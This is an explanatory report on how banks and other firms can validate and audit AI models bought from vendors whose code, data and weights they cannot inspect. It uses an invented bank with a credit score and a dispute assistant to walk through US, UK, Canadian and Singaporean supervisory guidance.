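# Auditing AI bought from vendors that the buyer cannot inspect

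## What firms buy from AI vendors and what they cannot see

A vendor model is an AI model, or a product containing one, that a firm buys or rents rather than builds. Banks use vendor models to score loan applicants, insurers to sort claims, hospitals to identify patients who may be deteriorating, and employers to rank job candidates. The buyer, also called the deploying firm, answers to its customers and its regulator for the decisions it makes using the model. The vendor usually withholds much of what the buyer would need to check the model: its code, its training data, and its weights, which are the numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an output.

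Auditing a vendor's model means finding out whether it works, whom it treats badly and where it fails, while another company holds much of the evidence. In *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, an opinion piece in the trade publication American Banker, McKenzie (2026) warns that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems that other firms designed and that the banks have little insight into. Other industries have the same problem, but bank supervisors have the most developed practice with bought models. The US agencies reissued their guidance on the subject in April 2026.

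### One bank and two products

A mid-sized bank that lends to households and issues credit cards might buy credit scores from one vendor. The bank sends the vendor each applicant's details and receives a score, along with a few coded reasons for it, such as a short credit history. The bank lends to applicants who score above a cut-off it chose and declines those who score below it.

The bank rents an assistant for card disputes from a second vendor. A customer writes that she does not recognise a charge of $240. The assistant reads her message, looks up the transaction, asks her a question or two, and recommends that the bank refund the money or reject the claim. The language model that does the reading and writing comes from a third company, which rents it to the second vendor through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which one firm's software sends requests to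 another's and gets answers back.

This arrangement is ordinary. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) mention that universities buy exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition, and that a copywriting tool repackages OpenAI's GPT-3. They expected organisations to add AI to their work mainly by renting it in this way.

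The bank buys each product as one item under one contract, but each is built from several layers of work. The table lists these layers for both products, from the training data to the bank's own settings. The bank is invented and real products vary, so the entries illustrate who typically knows what.

| Layer | Credit score | Dispute assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past borrowers' records. The score vendor chose and cleaned them; the lenders or credit bureaus that supplied them know how they collected them. The bank sees a summary at most. | Very large collections of text and other material. The model company knows what went in. The assistant vendor knows little more than the public does, and the bank knows no more than the vendor. |
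| Base model | The score vendor fits its own model and knows its form and weights. | The model company holds the weights. The assistant vendor can only send requests. |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a narrower job) | The vendor may refit the score for one type of lender, and knows which sample it used. | The assistant vendor picks example disputes and knows what they contain. The model company may run the adjusted model without knowing what it is for. |
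| Vendor software | Code that prepares the applicant's details, scales the result and selects the reason codes. Only the vendor sees it. | Code that fetches transactions, adds standing instructions and filters replies. The assistant vendor sees it; the model company sees only the requests that arrive. |
| Hosting | The vendor's own machines, or a cloud company's. The host knows the machines and little about the score. | Often two hosts, one for the vendor's software and one for the language model. The bank may know only the first. |
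| The bank's settings | The cut-off and any exceptions. The bank knows these; the vendor may not. | Refund limits, and which cases go to staff. The bank knows these, and the vendor may too, since its software stores them. |

No single firm knows every row in either column. The bank knows which borrowers repaid and which rejected customers turned out to be right about the charge, and the vendors learn these things only if the bank tells them.

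The bank can only partly fill in the upper rows from what model companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average score was about 41, and training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. No developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to report the model's abilities. This matters to a buyer because a model trained on the test questions will look better on the test than it does at work. The average in 2024 was 58, but the 2025 edition used new indicators and a different list of companies, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Some of the fall is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

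Scores also vary widely around the average, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the website that accompanies the study, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models. A buyer who cares about disclosure can therefore choose a more transparent developer. But the dispute assistant's vendor picks the language model, and the bank may have no say. The index also measures only what companies publish, and a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

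Even the list of firms involved can be hard to establish. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model providers, ran automated searches over more than 13,000 public documents, and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They call a firm "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and call the receiving firm "downstream". Their map is densest around the large model providers. Public documents leave out private deals, so such a map will miss links like a contract between a mid-sized bank and a specialist vendor. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the people and firms with a stake in AI supply chains, finds that these chains often grow with little documentation of which firms depend on which.

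### Responsibility split among firms that each see a part

Philosophers and political scientists have long discussed the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person to account when many people contribute to an outcome. Older software mostly came from one organisation, or from a vendor that had assembled components into a finished product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that rented AI makes the problem harder because separate companies still control their own components while the product runs.

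They call the limit of each company's view its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing beyond that. Our bank can see the assistant vendor and may have read the model company's name in the contract, but it cannot see the contractors who labelled data for the model company. The horizon also limits the view in the other direction, since the model company may not know that its model is helping to settle card disputes at a particular bank.

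Suppose the assistant begins to reject too many claims from customers who write imperfect English. The cause might be the language model's training data, the example disputes the vendor used for fine-tuning, a filter that misreads unusual spelling, or the bank's rule about which cases go to staff. It might also be a combination of these, each harmless alone. If anyone notices the pattern, the bank will notice it first, but it will have trouble tracing the cause.

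*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the firm that uses the system. Companies along the supply chain may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A company may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise from interactions between several companies' technologies and appear only once the user switches the system on. Disclosure rules could help with confidentiality but would do little about interaction risks, because no one knows about them before deployment.

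Cobbe and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual remedy of making a firm assess and manage the risks. A sound assessment requires knowing how the system was made and what it is used for, and they argue that in many cases no firm knows enough about both. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not count how often it holds. It seems to fit the dispute assistant much better than the credit score. A score vendor knows that lenders will use its product to decide on loans and can plan its tests for that use, whereas the company behind a general-purpose language model has to guess at thousands of uses.

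The buyer is also in a weak bargaining position. The bank may rely on the assistant around the clock, while losing the bank as a customer could barely affect the vendor. Providers can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts that disclaim liability and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service. Legal responsibility does not always match actual control. Cobbe and colleagues observe that under EU data protection law, the customer of an AI service will probably count as the "controller", with the main legal duties, and the provider as a "processor" that merely follows the customer's instructions, even though the provider decides most of what the system does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the regulated user's obligations.

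### Why vendors withhold information

Trade secrecy is the most familiar reason vendors withhold access. A credit score's formula is nearly the whole product, and a competitor who obtained it could offer much the same score without the years of work. The weights of a large language model take an even bigger investment to produce. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for much deeper access than auditors now get, but accept that leaks could compromise developers' trade secrets and could harm the public if they enabled misuse.

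That second danger is the security reason for withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It notes that criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems, and that developers may publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping people break them. The bank has a similar worry on a smaller scale, because a fraudster who had read the dispute assistant's standing instructions would know what story to tell to get a refund.

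Personal data is another obstacle. A credit-scoring model is trained on the loan histories of real people, who never agreed to let all the vendor's client banks look through those records. Privacy law, or the vendor's contract with whoever supplied the records, may forbid the vendor to share them. Replying to clients also costs money. A vendor with 2,000 client banks could face 2,000 differently worded questionnaires, along with requests for calls with its engineers. For a small client, the vendor may judge that the answers cost more than the account brings in.

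These reasons are legitimate, but some justify less secrecy than others. Trade secrecy is a good reason not to give the bank a copy of the model, but a weaker reason not to show it to an examiner bound by confidentiality. Privacy is a reason to withhold the loan files, though the vendor could still state which years and regions they cover and which kinds of borrower are scarce in them. The cost of answering every customer separately is a reason to answer once, thoroughly, in a form that all of them can use. Brundage and colleagues list this as an advantage of independent audits, since buyers could share one assessment.

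Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers also arrange their contracts and services to keep control while avoiding legal accountability. Some companies deny that outsiders need to inspect the inside of their systems. While lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google maintained that checking inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

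### Four kinds of access

Access comes in degrees, which are usually named with terms from software testing and computer security. Casper and colleagues define these terms as follows.

Black-box access is permission to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. The bank has this for both products as a customer, although the contract may restrict testing or charge for each request. It can submit invented applicants who differ only in how long they have lived at their current address and see how the score changes. It can run the score on past applicants whose repayment it already knows. It can send the assistant one complaint in twenty different wordings and compare the recommendations. But it cannot examine the parts of a product separately, so if the assistant refuses a claim, the bank cannot tell from black-box access whether the language model or the vendor's filter was responsible.

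Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, and how much it shows varies. For the credit score, the bank might see the exact probability of default from which the vendor derives a rounded score. For the assistant, it might see the probabilities that the language model gave to "refund" and "reject". Staff should review a recommendation at 51 to 49 but perhaps not one at 99 to 1, and without the probabilities the bank sees the same word on the screen in both cases. Brundage and colleagues also count the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer as grey-box access.

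White-box access lets an examiner study everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the values it computes internally as it handles an input), and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. The examiner can also fine-tune the model to find abilities it does not normally show. If the credit score is a simple formula, the bank can see how much each detail counts. The language model cannot be read this way, but white-box access makes other checks possible. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who fears that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If a separate program cannot predict from the model's internal values whether the user is a conservative or a liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence against that fault than any number of sample conversations could provide. The bank could ask for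 a similar check on whether the model's internal values reveal a customer's first language. But few mid-sized banks employ people who could do this work, and the assistant vendor cannot grant the access because the weights belong to the model company. In a variant called de facto white-box access, the examiner can run analyses on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how the model was made and is used: documents, source code, training data, deployment details, and the results of the developer's own tests. The bank might learn that its credit score is based on loans from years of low unemployment, or that the data leave out people whom earlier lenders turned away. It might also learn which failures the vendor's testers found in the assistant and what they did about them, and could then direct its own tests elsewhere. Outside-the-box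 access can range from a two-page summary to a full set of training records.

Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. It helps buyers to treat the data separately, because a vendor can describe where its data came from without revealing the model's weights.

### Validation, audit, assurance and attestation

These four words differ in who does the work and in what the bank may conclude from it, though sales material often uses them interchangeably.

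The bank is responsible for validation, the checks that it or someone it hires uses to judge whether a model works as intended and where it fails. Validation is part of model risk management, the wider practice by which banks inventory, test, monitor and govern the models they rely on. For the credit score, a validator might compare last year's scores with who has since fallen behind on payments, a method known as outcomes analysis. This tests whether the score works for this bank and its applicants, since a score that performs well across the country can still rank the bank's self-employed customers inaccurately.

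In an audit, a qualified examiner systematically reviews an organisation's records, technology and claims to establish whether stated information is accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. This is close to Brundage and colleagues' definition. In a third-party audit, the examiner is also independent of both the vendor and the buyer. Auditors need criteria to judge against, so an auditor may correctly report that the score vendor fully followed its own data policy without asking whether the policy was any good.

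Assurance is the confidence a reader can reasonably have in an auditor's conclusions. It depends on the audit's scope, the auditor's access, and the methods used. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from the stronger "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception, though they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Their scheme is for developers of the most capable models, not firms that only build on or deploy them. However, they add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. For the bank, this means that even an excellent report on the assistant vendor would not be fully credible without an audit of the language model.

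An attestation is a signed statement, by the vendor or by an auditor it pays, that certain facts hold or certain controls are in place. The vendor might attest that it does not train on the bank's customer messages. The closest item in Brundage and colleagues' scheme is the "written representation", a statement signed by management, which they list among several dozen sources of evidence an auditor might use. A bank that receives only an attestation has to ask who signed it and what that person examined before signing. Engineers also use the term "hardware attestation" for a different, technical mechanism, in which a chip produces cryptographically signed evidence of its own identity and configuration.

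### Five positions on closing the gap

Regulators, researchers, vendors and buyers disagree about who should audit vendors' AI and how much auditors need to see. Their proposals fall into five broad positions, some of which can be combined.

1. The buyer stays responsible and validates the model itself, using its own tests and whatever the vendor supplies. A stronger form holds that testing the results is enough.
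2. Independent auditors go inside the vendor and examine the model and the records of how the vendor made it.
3. Buyers rely on attestations and certificates that a vendor obtains once and shows to all its customers.
4. Regulators examine the vendor directly.
5. Buyers refuse to base high-stakes decisions on models that they cannot inspect.

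## Position one: the buyer stays responsible and validates the model

Bank supervisors hold that a bank stays responsible for a model it buys. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took this view in their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. Under the guidance, the duty to validate every component of a model "applies equally" to models that banks build and models they buy (FDIC, 2024).

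The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Bankers call the new guidance SR 26-2, which is the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In the guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies accept that a vendor may withhold the code, data and methodology that a bank would have for its own model, but they say the principles of model risk management "remain applicable".

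The agencies hold the bank responsible partly because similar models can carry different risks at two banks, and even a sound model becomes risky when a bank misuses it. So even a vendor that disclosed everything about its model could not do the whole validation for the bank.

The agencies define model risk in SR 26-2 as the potential for adverse financial consequences. This definition covers a score that leads a bank to approve people who then default. It is a poorer fit for a score that leads the bank to turn away reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood, which may cost the bank little. Those borrowers have to rely on other law, mainly the rules against discrimination in lending. The OCC's bulletin announcing the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on both safety and compliance.

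### Effective challenge

The agencies want banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about any changes it needs. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

When a bank buys a model, its validator is more independent of the developer than if colleagues had built it. But whoever at the bank chose the vendor and signed the contract would like the product to pass. Under SR 11-7, validators should generally have no stake in whether a model is found valid. The agencies now put less weight on reporting lines, and write in SR 26-2 that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is.

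Expertise is a harder problem for a mid-sized bank, whose validators may know lending well but have never built a scoring model. They will want to ask the people who built this one. SR 11-7 calls a model's developer an important source of information but warns banks not to rely on the developer alone. For a purchased score, the developer is the vendor, which also has a product to sell, and the bank may have few other sources.

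A validator's standing matters most when she finds a fault. She can hold back a colleague's model until it is fixed, but she cannot order a vendor to refit its score. She can instead get the bank to raise its cut-off, stop using the score for certain loans, add a manual review or look for another vendor. In SR 11-7, the agencies accepted changes to a model's use, as well as changes to the model itself, as evidence of a validator's influence. So a bank can still challenge a bought model effectively, though mostly by changing its own conduct.

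### Validating a purchased credit score

Both the old and the new guidance divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose the bank can run applicants through the credit scoring model and see the results, and has a ten-page technical summary from the vendor and repayment records for its own borrowers.

Conceptual soundness concerns whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose, including its assumptions, its choice of data and the tests its developers ran. For a score built in-house, a validator would read the code, ask why each variable is there, inspect the sample of past loans, and refit the model with different choices to see what changed. She can do little of this with a purchased score. *Validating vendor models*, by RiskSpan, a firm that does this work for clients, lists the usual obstacles: validators cannot interview the developer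 or read the code, the documentation is inadequate, the development data and evidence are missing, and it is unclear what the custom settings do.

The validator can still compare the borrowers described in the summary with the bank's own applicants. If the vendor fitted the score to loans from years of low unemployment, she has little evidence about how it will perform in a recession. If the summary doesn't say which years the loans came from, she records that as a limitation.

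She can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing an applicant's details slightly to see how far the score moves. SR 11-7 treats an unexpectedly large movement as a sign of an unstable model, and suggests varying several inputs at once to find interactions. One extra month at the current address might add two points for most invented applicants and forty for those with only one credit card. The bank would then know where the score is unstable, but not why. It cannot test every combination, because ten inputs with five plausible values each make nearly ten million, and the vendor may charge for every request.

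Benchmarking is another partial substitute. The bank could score 5,000 past applicants with a second vendor's product and look closely at those on whom the two products disagree. Scores that agree closely may still share an error if both were built from the same credit bureau's records. The agencies warned in SR 11-7 that a good match can give a bank false comfort, but they accept in SR 26-2 that, for some models, benchmarking or measures of interpretability may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory.

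The bank can still do almost all of the usual outcomes analysis, because the evidence belongs to the bank. For example, if the vendor publishes the default rate it expects in each band of scores, the bank can compare those rates with what happened to loans it made, say, two years ago.

| Score band | Loans | Vendor's expected default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
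| High | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 44 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 128 |
| Low | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 190 |

The score ranks borrowers correctly, since actual default rates rise from 1.1% to 3.2% to 9.5% as scores fall. But it badly understates the risk in the low band, where actual defaults exceeded the prediction by 70. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would typically move that count by only about 11 (the square root of 2,000 × 0.06 × 0.94). Defaults are not independent, however, because one factory closure can hit hundreds of households, so the validator would look for a local shock before blaming the score. Whatever the cause, the bank can raise its cut-off or apply an overlay (an adjustment to the model's output).

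The bank can compare scores with repayment only for the applicants it approved, because it never learns whether those it declined would have repaid. If a score is too harsh on some group, the bank's records will contain little evidence of it. Loans also take months or years to go bad, so for a new product the bank would have to run the score on old applications, using only the information it had at the time.

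Ongoing monitoring means checking whether the score still works as applicants, loans and the economy change. The bank can do much of this itself. It can check that the data it sends are accurate and complete, and watch whether more applicants than usual fall into the low band. It can also track overrides, cases where a loan officer goes against the score. The agencies considered frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, a sign that the model needs revision. If officers approve 300 self-employed applicants whom the score would have declined, and those borrowers repay well, the bank learns something about a group it would otherwise never have observed. This evidence is limited because the officers presumably picked the most promising applicants.

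SR 11-7 called for controls that let only approved people change a model's code and that log every change for audit. When a bank buys a score, the vendor runs those controls. The bank cannot monitor the vendor's code, so it depends on the vendor to report updates.

### What the agencies dropped in 2026

SR 11-7's section on vendor products set expectations for both banks and vendors. As RiskSpan quotes it, banks should bring vendor products into their model risk management "following the same principles as applied to in-house models", with some adjustment to the process. Banks were to require evidence from the vendor about the product's components, design and intended use. The agencies also expected vendors to supply test results, state their models' limitations, monitor performance and disclose their findings to clients. A bank that could not see the code might have to rely more on sensitivity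 analysis and benchmarking. It was also to check the model against its own outcomes and plan for the vendor ending support.

Customised products required more work. According to a vendor-validation paper by GARP (2015), an association of risk managers, a bank is expected to document and justify its custom settings and investigate whether the vendor's data or assumptions suit its own situation.

SR 26-2 has two paragraphs on vendors. The agencies consider it sound practice to understand the vendor's model, "including its conceptual soundness, design, development data, and performance". The bank, or someone it hires, should validate the product, monitor it and compare its outputs with outcomes. The bank should also document and evaluate any customisation. The agencies left out the list of things that vendors should supply, the advice to rely on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when the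 code is closed, and the call for contingency plans.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the new expectations for vendor models as "streamlined", and banks do have fewer items to work through. But they have also lost an argument they could use with reluctant vendors. Under SR 11-7, a small bank could tell a vendor that its supervisor wanted developmental evidence, and that the vendor's other bank customers would need it too. Losing that argument may matter more to small banks than to large ones, because a vendor can more easily do without a small bank's business.

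The agencies also loosened other requirements. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas under SR 26-2 the timing depends on the model and how the bank uses it. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), broad principles have replaced detailed duties for boards and senior managers, the annual review of policies, and a list of tasks for internal auditors. The OCC had already told community banks, in its October 2025 bulletin *Model Risk Management*, that they could fit the frequency and nature of validation to their own risks and that its guidance did not require them to validate every year.

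### Which banks and models SR 26-2 covers

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. They generally exclude smaller ones, except those with significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are numerous and complex or because they do business outside traditional community banking. A bank with $12 billion in assets that decides most of its loans with a purchased score might fall under the exception, but the agencies give no numerical threshold for significant exposure.

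Even large banks may depart from the guidance. The agencies write that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for skipping the vendor section, but could still object if the bank endangered itself by making many loans based on a score that nobody had checked.

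In October 2026, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the banking regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senator was concerned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI-related risks.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI that fits the agencies' definition of a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. It therefore covers the credit score but not the dispute assistant. If the score vendor began using a language model to extract income figures from applicants' bank statements, the bank would have to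 work out for itself how much of the product the guidance still covered.

In a footnote, regulators tell banks to let their existing risk management and governance guide the controls on excluded tools. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agentic AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face the risks whether or not definitive guidance exists. He is right about the obligation, but it is awkward that banks have only a footnote on the products they understand least when they have detailed principles for those they can test fairly well.

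The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no duties.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the US government's label for artificial intelligence. The term does not mean superhuman AI, and the framework covers everyday uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers other AI. The agency prepared the text with AI's help, and a human reviewed, edited and approved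 it.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars, with some components in more than one. The last column of the table shows how each pillar applies to the invented bank's dispute assistant.

| Pillar | Components | An examiner's question about the dispute assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it issue refunds, or only recommend them? |
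| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to a customer whose valid claim it rejects? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who approves a rejection, and where do customers' messages go? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for it? |
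| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can staff handle disputes if the vendor's service fails? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence does the bank have that its controls work? |

The OCC suggests that a bank could base the strictness of its controls more on the potential consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. In the agency's example, a simple rule-following agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) summarises the framework's components and distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", somebody approves an output before the bank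 acts on it. With a "human on the loop", somebody monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. If the bank let the assistant pay refunds of up to $250 unaided, the customer with the $240 charge would get her money without anyone approving it.

The OCC places third-party and vendor risk in the assurance pillar, together with testing, documentation and internal audit. These components provide evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. An examiner who follows this arrangement would look partly for such evidence when reviewing a vendor relationship. Under other headings, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to its reliance on models that a third party supplies or continuously updates. It may revisit its privacy assessment when the provider or the model changes. Its internal reports may cover concentrations, such as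 several products that depend on one model company.

The appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC also recognises that these systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. A bank that submits a complaint once and sees the right recommendation has therefore learned little, and would learn more by submitting the same complaint many times. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. For example, an assistant that handles 99% of disputes well might make nearly all its errors on claims from customers who write imperfect English.

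Auditability depends on records the bank starts keeping before it switches the system on. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for, who may use it, which data it can reach, what it may do, and when a human should review or suspend it. The bank may repeat this after a material change. An examiner can then compare what the system did with what the bank intended. The OCC's data governance component also covers data the system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs.

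The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks do not have to assess themselves against it. But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported for Reuters that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Banks seem likely to do so here, since a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. The framework may therefore influence contracts with AI vendors, although it contains no requirement for them.

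### The state examiners' playbook

Seven weeks earlier, the state agencies' umbrella group released a similar aid, a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most US banks are far smaller than $30 billion, so the playbook can cover many that the federal agencies generally leave out of SR 26-2.

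Like the OCC's framework, the playbook guides examiners and creates no new duties for banks. But it may help a small bank that has no one who knows what to ask an AI vendor. The bank can start from the examiners' questions and forward the ones that only the vendor can answer.

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues more generally that examiners already have some of the tools they need to check that banks' AI operates safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules. The argument is strongest for a bank's own governance, which examiners have long inspected, and weaker for evidence that only the vendor holds, unless supervisors examine the vendor too.

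### Guidance on vendors in general

In 2023 the three federal agencies issued separate joint guidance on banks' relationships with third parties, whatever product they supply. It covers planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and the end of the relationship. It does not exclude generative AI, so it applies to the dispute assistant's vendor. The agencies again say that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law.

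The 2023 guidance covers vendors that refuse to share information or are not free to. The bank should identify and document what it could not find out, understand the risks that follow, and consider how to reduce them. It might obtain other information, add controls or monitoring, or choose a different vendor. For the dispute assistant, the bank's file might record that the vendor could not describe the language model's training data, and that staff therefore review every rejected claim above $100.

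This advice is more practical for the buyer of a closed product than anything in the vendor section of SR 26-2. Regulators proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance in September 2026, but it changes nothing for banks until it is final.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also keeps responsibility with the buyer, but it asks more of banks that use vendor models than SR 26-2 does, since a bank must form a view of the vendor's validation as well as its own. Its model risk principles, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to satisfy themselves that vendor models have been validated to the banks' own standards, to check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and to analyse outcomes from their own use. It also expects a named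 senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk management.

Canada's federal supervisor published guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect in May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft guidelines on AI risk, released for consultation in November 2025, go further by covering generative AI and AI agents, whether a firm develops them or obtains them from a third party. The draft would therefore cover a Singaporean bank's use of the same dispute assistant that falls outside SR 26-2 at an American bank.

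### Can buyers get the understanding that supervisors want?

Critics object that supervisors ask for knowledge a buyer cannot get. McKenzie urges banks to ask their vendors hard questions, but a vendor can decline to answer. In SR 26-2, the agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a model's code, data or methodology, yet in the next paragraph they call it sound practice to understand the model's design and development data. They do not explain how a bank should gain that understanding without the missing information.

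Supervisors could reasonably reply that a vendor can describe its data without sharing it, and that even a two-page description would answer many of a validator's questions.

The work also scales with materiality, which in SR 26-2 depends on how much a model's output matters to the bank's decisions and on what the model is for. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model, such as a purchased tool that sorts internal mail, on a list, monitor its performance and notice if its role grows.

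Where important checks are impossible, a bank can use compensating controls. Under SR 11-7, if scarce data or other limitations kept a bank from completing validation before using a model, it was expected to document this, inform users and senior managers, and reduce the uncertainty through other controls. The bank was expected to reject a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix. SR 26-2 gives limits on use and closer monitoring as examples of controls for when a bank has to use a model before validating it.

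Scaling validation to a model's materiality resolves the critics' objection only for models that matter little. The agencies want the most rigorous validation for the most material models, but a vendor does not disclose more because a bank relies more heavily on its product. A credit score used to decide every consumer loan is highly material, but the bank still cannot see its code.

Compensating controls help more with such a model, though they limit the damage from a fault without necessarily revealing it. If staff review every application in the low band, the bank will lose less money there, but it may never find out why the score misjudges those applicants. This is tolerable for the credit score, because borrowers' repayments will reveal many of its errors over time.

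The bank gets less evidence of the dispute assistant's errors. It finds out that a valid claim was rejected only when the customer appeals or a later investigation confirms the fraud, and some customers will give up and pay the $240. To find those errors, staff would have to reinvestigate a random sample of rejected claims, including ones that nobody had complained about. The bank can do this without the vendor's permission, but it would be paying people to repeat some of the work it bought the assistant to do.

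## A stronger form of position one: testing results is enough

A bank that reinvestigates rejected claims learns how often the dispute assistant was wrong to reject them, but not why. Some auditors think that is enough for accountability. They argue that the bank can judge a model by checking how its decisions affected real people, without seeing its code, weights or training data.

### What an audit is for

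Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, makes this case most directly in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. Replying to Casper and colleagues, she argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever sets out to fix the problem should work out where. If hospital software treats Black patients badly, the auditor's job is done once she has shown this. O'Neil would keep the two jobs apart, since an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

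This division of labour suits a buyer. The bank can change only how it uses a vendor's score, so it mainly needs to know whether the score fails and for whom.

O'Neil also doubts that inspecting a model would explain much. In *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), a statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, she writes that people struggle to explain the predictions of even a simple regression, and that nobody can account for each word a large language model produces. Her point applies better to the dispute assistant than to a simple credit score.

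She prefers to work from records of past decisions because they show how a system treated actual people, whereas invented inputs show only how it treats the cases a tester thought of. A validator might vary an invented applicant's income or time at an address, but probably wouldn't think to invent a nurse whose credit history is split between two files, one under her maiden name. The bank's records may contain forty such people. Records also contain cases in their true proportions, so the bank can tell a fault that affects one applicant in ten from one that affects one in ten thousand.

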